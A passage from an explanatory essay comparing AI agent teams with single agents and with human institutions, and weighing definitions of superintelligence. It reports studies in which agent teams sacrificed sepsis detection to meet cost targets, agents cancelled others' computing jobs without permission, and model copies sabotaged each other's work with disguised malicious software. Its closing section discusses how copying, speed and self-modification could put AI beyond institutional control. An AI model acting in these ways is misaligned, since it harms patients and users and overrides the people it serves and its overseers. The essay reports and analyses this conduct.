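Neither project compared a team with one agent working alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and small teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In one of the four kinds of team, the members worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the other three, the members reported to a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or did both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and organisation.

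The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| Finding information online | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 35 | 17 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among several agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third studies the effect on its operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. Teams with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent.

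On the Minecraft tasks, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. The steps in these tasks have to be done in order. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. Teams split this into separate jobs for a researcher, a stock-checker and a builder, although looking up the recipe took one step and everyone could already see the stock. They used their budget on messages about a task that needed three steps.

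Over all the tasks, the average team did almost exactly as well as one agent. Adding agents tended to make results worse when one agent could already complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there was less room to improve and coordination still took as much effort. This is only a rough rule, since teams of equals did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

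The fixed budget makes this a strict test, because a company that sets up a team of agents usually wants to use more computing power than one agent could. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are probably out of date, but stronger models will not make it possible to divide up a task whose steps must be done in order.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test without a fixed computing budget. Forty-five agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents who worked separately on assigned sections of code found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and about half of its finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the parts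 of the code that both methods covered, they found about the same number of flaws per token.

So the team's main advantage was being able to choose where to search. Its members also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, as members of human teams do.

Software development is harder to divide because one agent's changes can break another's. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together, the larger groups got a smaller share of their work into the finished game, and all the games were bad. Some newer models avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. In experiments on web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. This resembles Brooks's law, although Brooks's law concerns a project's duration rather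 than its token use.

### Do AI teams defer to their best member?

When agents run on different models, one may know much more about a question than the rest. The delegation argument then applies, so the team should let that agent answer.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether teams of AI agents perform as well as their expert member. Teams of four agents discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. In one exercise, they imagined being adrift at sea and ranked 15 items by usefulness. One agent had received the US Coast Guard's reasoning about every item. The teams' rankings had 56 per cent more error than that agent's own ranking. When the researchers told the teams which agent was the expert, the figure was 59 per cent, so identifying the expert made no real difference.

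The agents knew which teammate was the expert but kept looking for a middle position. In a similar exercise about the Moon, the expert explained why a heater was nearly useless, and another agent proposed ranking it eighth as a compromise. Teams that deferred more to their expert did better on two of the three exercises. Teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of two did.

Pappu and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which human groups did as well as their expert once they knew who that was. Because their own ranking exercises used small, old models, they also tested stronger ones on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

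| Test | Best single model | Team that did not know the expert | Team that knew the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
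| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The paper's headline figure, that teams fell as much as 41 per cent short of their best member, compares the second column of scores with the last. The best member is chosen separately for each question, which is like picking the closest guess for each jar of sweets after someone has counted them. Teams that were not told who the expert was did clearly worse than the best single model only in mathematics. Teams that were told usually did better than that model, but the researchers had identified the strongest member for each question, which nobody would normally know.

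The habit of compromising also has an advantage. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the rankings, the team's result hardly suffered. A group that readily defers to confident experts can be misled by an agent that falsely claims expertise.

AI teams also often fail at hidden profiles, tasks in which the group must combine facts that are each known to only one member. Anthropic gave groups of four agents such decisions, including which candidate to hire. Groups using its Mythos 5 model chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, but groups using its other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. As in the human experiments, some agents never mentioned the decisive fact, and others did not press it once the group seemed to agree.

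### When safety is nobody's job

The engineers who built the 737 MAX divided the work so thoroughly that its chief engineer missed a fatal combination of facts. AI teams can fail in a similar way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 12 tasks, teams got more done but behaved less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause.

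In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis meant a death. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between saving money and saving lives. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first target, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

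A single agent usually leaned towards safety, while a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, leaned towards saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

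The manager had split the program into eight parts, and each coder worked on one. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Some agents decided that fixing the problem was somebody else's responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

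The gap averaged 24 points across the five models. It fell to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing. This is strong evidence but not proof, because runs that differ in testing may also differ in other ways. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the results less clearly.

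The best approach was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Neither a group chat nor asking agents to review each other's work reliably helped. Unlike the MAX's chief engineer, an AI safety lead can read every line of a small program in minutes, though it too might struggle with an aircraft.

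### Agents that serve different people

The agents in the sepsis experiment had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams whose agents each acted for a different person but had to share a resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. It compared these teams with a single agent that acted for everyone.

In the budget test, 4 to 16 researchers each had computing jobs to run overnight, but there was not enough money to run them all. A single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not.

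Many agents did nothing. With a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Other agents were too forceful. Those running on OpenAI's models or Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times a night. This usually improved the group's total result, but the researchers whose jobs were affected would probably have been unhappy.

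At the clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5's team still usually had the facts it needed. In 80 per cent of the cases where the team failed a patient, at least one agent eventually had all the facts about why the case was urgent. The agents did not act on those facts, and often booked a later day to avoid moving anyone's appointment.

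This problem resembles governments' handling of pandemics and the climate, but it was much easier to fix. Clear instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate at the clinic from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84. In the budget test, adding a leader with instructions to get the most valuable work done also lifted teams of four and eight above the single agent. Experimenters can order every agent to follow a leader, but nobody can order 193 governments to do so. Agents that work for rival companies may be similarly hard to coordinate, because their owners would have to agree on who leads.

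Direct conflict between agents can do more harm than neglect. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies assumed that someone was obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work, sometimes with disguised malicious software. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, but with two older models, most groups either resolved the conflict by force or never resolved it.

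### A society of agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect AI to become more powerful mainly through groups like these. They predict that intelligence will grow "like a city", with billions of people and perhaps trillions of agents, rather than through one enormous mind that improves itself until it surpasses humanity. All three work with a research team at Google.

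They argue partly from history. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on earlier generations' knowledge, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no single member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy that depended on them. This argument is close to Joseph Henrich's view that individual cleverness is mostly a product of shared culture. AI models learn from the same culture when they train on human writing.

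Their other argument is about single models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When developers reward such a model only for correct answers, its reasoning starts to resemble a conversation between speakers with different views who question and correct each other. Evans and colleagues report that strengthening this conversational style makes the models more accurate. They conclude that developers should work as hard on institutions for agents as on the agents themselves. A court, for example, relies on the roles of judge, lawyer and jury, regardless of who fills them.

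The evidence from single models also counts against the need for teams. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, it gets that benefit without having to compress information into messages. In Kim and colleagues' planning tasks, one agent beat every team. The single-model evidence also makes the thesis hard to refute, since any success by a single model can be attributed to a small society inside it.

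The network scientist Petter Holme wrote a friendly reply, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He pointed out that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, and that science now seems to produce less for each unit of effort. He suggested that collective intelligence and collective stupidity might already roughly cancel out, in which case neither people nor AI agents would get much further. Holme did not claim to know whether this was true, and wanted researchers to find out before going ahead.

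The wall that Holme imagined has not appeared, at least in mathematics, where agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than six months after the reply. Holme also warned against drawing conclusions about AI society from human society, because the two may develop in different directions. That warning has held up better, since the ability to copy a team member is already one large difference between them.

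### What copying changes

A human team that wants another expert has to find one or spend years training one. OpenAI could run thousands of copies of its best model at once, and it switched the agents to a better version when one became available during the Navier–Stokes project. New staff slow a project down because they need training, but new copies only have to learn the state of the project, which Prove2Me's tree made easy. Each copy also has the same broad knowledge, so a team of copies can cover many fields without recruiting a specialist in each.

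Agents also communicate far faster than people. The Navier–Stokes agents sent about eight messages a second for 88 hours, and because they wrote instead of speaking, none had to wait for a turn. But fast messages don't help if an agent never mentions the fact that matters, or if everyone who reads about a problem leaves it to someone else. They also don't shorten work that has to be done one step after another, which is the limit Amdahl's law describes.

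Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices, a weakness that human teams have in a milder form. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked 50 agents running on a GPT model to choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

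Shared habits also limit how much a team gains from averaging its members' judgements. Suppose each agent's estimate has an average squared error of σ², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the errors average out to zero over many questions, the average of n estimates has a squared error of:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between agents' errors (ρ) is 0.5 and the variance of each agent's error (σ²) is 400, as for the people guessing sweets, the average squared error is 220 with ten agents and just over 200 with 10,000. Adding copies beyond the first few therefore reduces the error very little, and even 10,000 do no better than two guessers with unrelated errors.

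Copies of the same model can work better as a group when each starts from something different. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide up work to complete as many of eight jobs as possible. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.3 when each saw a different number. The numbers carried no useful information, but having different ones kept the agents from all making the same choice.

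OpenAI did something similar when it gave its groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. This widens the search, but it will not remove an error that every copy learned in training. A team needs a different model, a person or a checker such as Lean to catch that kind of error.

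## Measuring AI against one person or against everyone

The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did something no mathematician had managed in about 90 years, so few people would object to calling them superhuman at that task. Most claims that an AI system is "human-level" or "superhuman" are harder to judge, because the comparison may be with a typical adult, the best expert in the world or a large company.

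Most definitions of AGI compare AI with a single person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. But OpenAI's 2018 definition is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *AGI*, a short guide from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Teams do much of that work, and the definition doesn't specify whether an AI has to outperform the whole team or only one member. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people differ so much in ability that there is no single human level, so even one person is an uncertain standard.

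### Each person in turn, or everyone together

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) rank AI systems by how well they perform relative to skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so an AI that writes English is compared with fluent, literate adults. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one task. A system that was superhuman across a wide range of tasks would be a superintelligence.

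"100 per cent of humans" means each human individually, not humanity as a whole. If the scheme covered companies, Boeing would be superhuman at designing aircraft, because no engineer could design a 777 alone. The only human group in the scheme is Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which is listed under "No AI".

The top level still requires more than any one person can do. The best chess player, the best translator and the best tax lawyer are different people, and a general superhuman system would have to beat each of them in their own field. It would need a group's range of skills, but it would not have to beat a group working together.

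In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines AGI relative to a time limit, t. For most kinds of thinking, a t-AGI does better work than the majority of experts could do in time t. A one-second AGI recognises objects, a one-hour AGI can sit exams or give legal opinions, and a one-month AGI can write a large piece of software. Ngo also defines a (t,n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people who work together for time t. By superintelligence, he usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

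Ngo stops at one year because longer projects nearly always split into shorter tasks that don't require anyone to understand the whole. If so, enough well-coordinated copies of a one-year AGI could do almost anything an organisation can. The classification of finite simple groups mostly supports this, since mathematicians worked on separate cases. But the engineers of the 737 MAX also split the work, and they missed a danger that only someone with a view of the whole could see.

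A reader objected that learning a profession such as surgery takes people longer than a year. Another pointed out that a leading physicist can answer some questions in one second only because of decades of earlier thought. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to test an AI on exactly the questions one expert has been studying. Even so, t measures only the time people spend on a task and leaves out the years they spent preparing for it.

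Google DeepMind's more recent *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person. Under its definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must also finish sooner, perhaps ten times as fast or more.

| Definition of superintelligence | Whom the AI must beat | How long the people have |
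|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every skilled individual, one at a time | Not specified |
| Ngo | 8 billion people together | 1 year |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts together | 10 years |

Which group standard is harder to meet depends on the task. Ngo's group of 8 billion people puts in 8 billion years of work in one year, while 20,000 experts put in 200,000 years of work over a decade. But only the experts have time to finish a job with ten steps that each take a year and must be done in order.

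Ngo also sets no time limit for the AI. Genewein and colleagues suggest a tenfold speed requirement, which would be impossible to meet for some tasks. For example, even instant thinking would have made Moderna's vaccine project at most 2.6 times as fast. The speed requirement makes sense only for the thinking part of a job.

### An ideal collective with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues use "collective" to mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or a group of the ideal size. Such a group can never do worse than its best member, because it always finds that person and defers when it should. In Steiner's terms, it has no process losses, so it achieves its full potential.

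No real collective meets this ideal. On move 54 against Kasparov, an ideal World team would have played one of the drawing moves that three of its advisers recommended. An ideal Boeing would have combined what its staff knew about MCAS, and ideal governments would have acted on the estimates of pandemic losses. An AI could therefore set priorities better than real governments do and still fall short of the ideal collective.

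The ideal collective is useful for describing a very capable system but hard to use as a test, because nobody can observe it. For example, nobody has given tens of thousands of coordinated mathematicians ten years to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, so we don't know whether they would solve it.

Genewein and colleagues specify 2010 technology because people do more with better tools, so the human standard would otherwise rise as technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer, and no AI could ever count as superhuman. The ten-year limit and the 2010 tools are meant to rule this out.

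Any cut-off date has odd effects. By 2010, chess programs could beat the world champion, but Go programs could not beat top professionals. With a 2010 cut-off, the ideal collective would therefore play chess better than any human ever has, but Go only about as well as the best humans.

For some purposes, AI should be compared with people who have today's tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in such tests should have AI tools, but they give the example of a self-driving car. To decide whether the car is safe enough, we should compare it with a driver who has modern safety technology, because that driver is the real alternative. To measure how far AI has come, it is better to compare it with people who have the tools of a fixed date.

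Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people hardly improves its results. This definition is harder to meet. Suppose the average squared error is 100 for an AI's estimates and 400 for a human team's. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best combination gives the AI four-fifths of the weight and has an average squared error of 0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 400 = 80. The AI is much more accurate than the team, but adding the team's estimates still reduces the error by a fifth, so the people are not obsolete.

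They decided against this definition partly because people might misread it. Even if nobody could improve the system's thinking, people would still have to use it to produce things they found worthwhile.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI agents, METR's time horizon, compares them with individuals. METR gives skilled professionals and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software and research, then times the people and records how often each system succeeds. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

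METR's original method fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people t hours and the system's horizon is h, the chance of success is:

1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the system completes 90 per cent of three-hour tasks and 10 per cent of 243-hour tasks. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can safely hand over every shorter task. Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind the measure, explains in a January note for METR (2026) that the horizon is the amount of sequential human work that the system can replace. The system itself may work for far less than 27 hours, since AI systems are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do.

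The curve is based on the assumption that multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

The human times are also uncertain. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR update, 2026). METR usually averages the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent but hardly changed how fast they were doubling. Kwa says top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR timed. If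 they took half as long, a 27-hour horizon would equal 13.5 hours of their work.

The 777's designers put in about 4,500 years of work, or 9 million hours. If the scale could be extended to the work of an organisation, a horizon of 27 hours would have to double a little over 18 times to reach that figure, which would take about five and a half years at the current rate.

But that calculation doesn't predict when an AI could design an airliner, because the scale is based on how long tasks take one person, and no one person has ever designed an airliner. Kwa also notes that all of METR's tasks were self-contained, while most human tasks that last for months require collaboration. So a system could have a very long horizon without having shown that it could agree on an interface with 237 other teams.

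Even a single employee may be a harder standard than METR's tasks suggest, because employees know their organisation and decide what is worth doing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons estimated from METR's scale are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios depend on Naam's extrapolations, but METR's scale plausibly does give longer horizons than real work does. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

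### What the Remote Labor Index measures

For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 paid freelance projects in fields including architecture, game development and data analysis, each with the client's brief and the professional's finished work. Half the projects took the professional at least 11.5 hours, and half cost at least $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by November 2026.

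The projects cover 23 kinds of work, so no single freelancer could do them all well. A system that scored 100 per cent would have the breadth of hundreds of specialists, but it would have matched them one project at a time.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with other people, which makes the test repeatable but removes much of what organisations do. The index is also small by an organisation's standards. Its 240 projects together took a little over 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

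A real test of AI against organisations would give the same large project to an AI and to several organisations. This would be expensive, because ten professionals working for a month would put in about 1,670 hours. At $100 an hour, one attempt would cost about $167,000, and researchers would need several attempts to learn how much teams differ.

### One imaginary system, scored twice

Suppose only one copy of an AI system is running, and it thinks slightly better than the best human at every kind of task and ten times as fast. The table compares it with the best individual and with what real collectives did.

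| Task | Against the best individual | Against the actual collective |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing chess moves | Slightly ahead | Ahead of the crowds that voted |
| Proving the classification of finite simple groups | Ahead: 25 years instead of 250 | About level: mathematicians took roughly 30 years, apart from the missing case |
| Designing the 777 | Ahead: 450 years instead of 4,500 | Far behind: Boeing's design phase took 2 years |
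| Deciding whether Moderna's vaccine worked | Ahead, but only by minutes | Ahead: authorisation took 18 days |
| Forecasting next year's events | Slightly ahead | Probably behind a team of superforecasters |
| Dividing money between pandemics and other threats | Slightly ahead | Ahead, if it controls the money |
| Keeping to a climate plan for 50 years | Ahead, if somebody keeps it running | More consistent, but unable to make countries comply |
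| Estimating the risk from AI by 2100 | Nobody can score this yet | Quicker to reach one view, which may be wrong |

This system is a superintelligence by the standard of Morris and colleagues, yet it would need 450 years to design an aircraft that Boeing's engineers designed in two years. It beats real collectives mainly when they lose time reaching agreement or fail to stick to one plan, and it does worst when they can divide an enormous amount of work among their members. Calling it "superhuman" would therefore tell us very little unless we also said which standard we were using.

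The result also depends on what counts as one system. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. The steps in the 777's design that had to be done in sequence took at most two years, since the engineers finished on time. If our system ran 10,000 copies at ten times the engineers' speed, those steps would take about ten weeks, and the copies could split up all the other work and finish it in about 16 days. The whole design would take roughly three months.

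That calculation assumes perfect coordination and no waiting for physical tests. Real teams of agents often coordinate badly, so the copies might take much longer. But adding copies might still let a system that is far behind Boeing beat it, without making any copy more intelligent.

### If institutions are already superhuman, is superhuman AI new?

Some people argue that societies have lived with superhuman institutions for centuries, so superhuman AI would be nothing new. Whether or not a large company has a mind, it has more knowledge available to it than any of its employees, can outlive its founders and may pursue aims that many of its staff dislike. Some companies, such as tobacco companies, have done great harm. Societies responded with courts, regulators, competition and elections. These controls work imperfectly, but no company has escaped all of them and taken over the world. On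 this view, a company or government would also own any powerful AI, so the existing controls would already apply to it.

The answer depends on the standard of comparison, as it does for Weyl's claim that corporations are already superintelligent. Institutions outperform any one person, but they can't meet the standard set by Genewein and colleagues, which is to outperform the best that human groups could do. The argument therefore shows that people can live with systems that outperform any individual, but not that they could control a system that outperformed every institution, including the regulators.

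Arbital sets out Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking the comparison misleading. It contrasts corporations with a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This example exaggerates the contrast, because some of the differences, such as a willingness to kill everyone, are specific to it. The differences in speed, copying, unity of purpose and self-modification could apply to a much wider range of AI systems.

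Genewein and colleagues' list of digital advantages overlaps with these. An AI can take in and produce information faster than a person, think faster and hold more in its working memory. It can also move to another computer, copy itself exactly with its memories, and share what one copy learns directly with the others. All six advantages grow with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues also mention possible disadvantages, such as higher energy use. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they communicate so slowly, and that machines may never need to develop such models.

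Speed is the best supported of the differences Yudkowsky describes. A corporation thinks no faster than its staff, and the institutions that control it work at the same pace. The 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after its first crash. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as people could do over three years of human thinking in that time. Arbital adds that speed could turn a small lead over rival AI projects into a large one. For example, a two-month lead would give an AI ten times as fast as people enough time for 20 months of human-speed work. Speed matters less when the AI has to wait for a factory, an experiment or a person's decision, so a control that makes it wait could work quite well.

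An AI workforce is also much easier to enlarge than a human one, because AI can be copied. But the larger workforce would still need managing, because today's teams of agents, unlike the copies Arbital describes, do not cooperate perfectly.

Unity of purpose may matter most for safety. Employees have families, consciences and a fear of prison, so a corporation rarely pursues its interests against those of everyone inside it. An executive may refuse to commit a crime that would profit the company, for example, because the executive could go to prison for it. Copies of an AI system that all shared one goal might have no such reason to refuse. The same unity would help a well-intentioned system keep to a climate plan for 50 years. It is uncertain whether future systems will be this united, because training may not give every copy the same stable goal.

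The comparison is changing fastest in self-modification. A corporation can reorganise its staff but can't redesign their brains, and Arbital notes that attempts to make companies think better often end in more bureaucracy. An AI could improve the algorithms it runs on, though at present people and AI systems do this together. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase.

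Outsiders can't easily check that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The figure also doesn't show that the acceleration will continue. But a company whose AI helps build better AI can now improve a large part of its own thinking, which Arbital thought corporations couldn't do. So the institutions that build AI may be the first that past experience with corporations no longer describes well.
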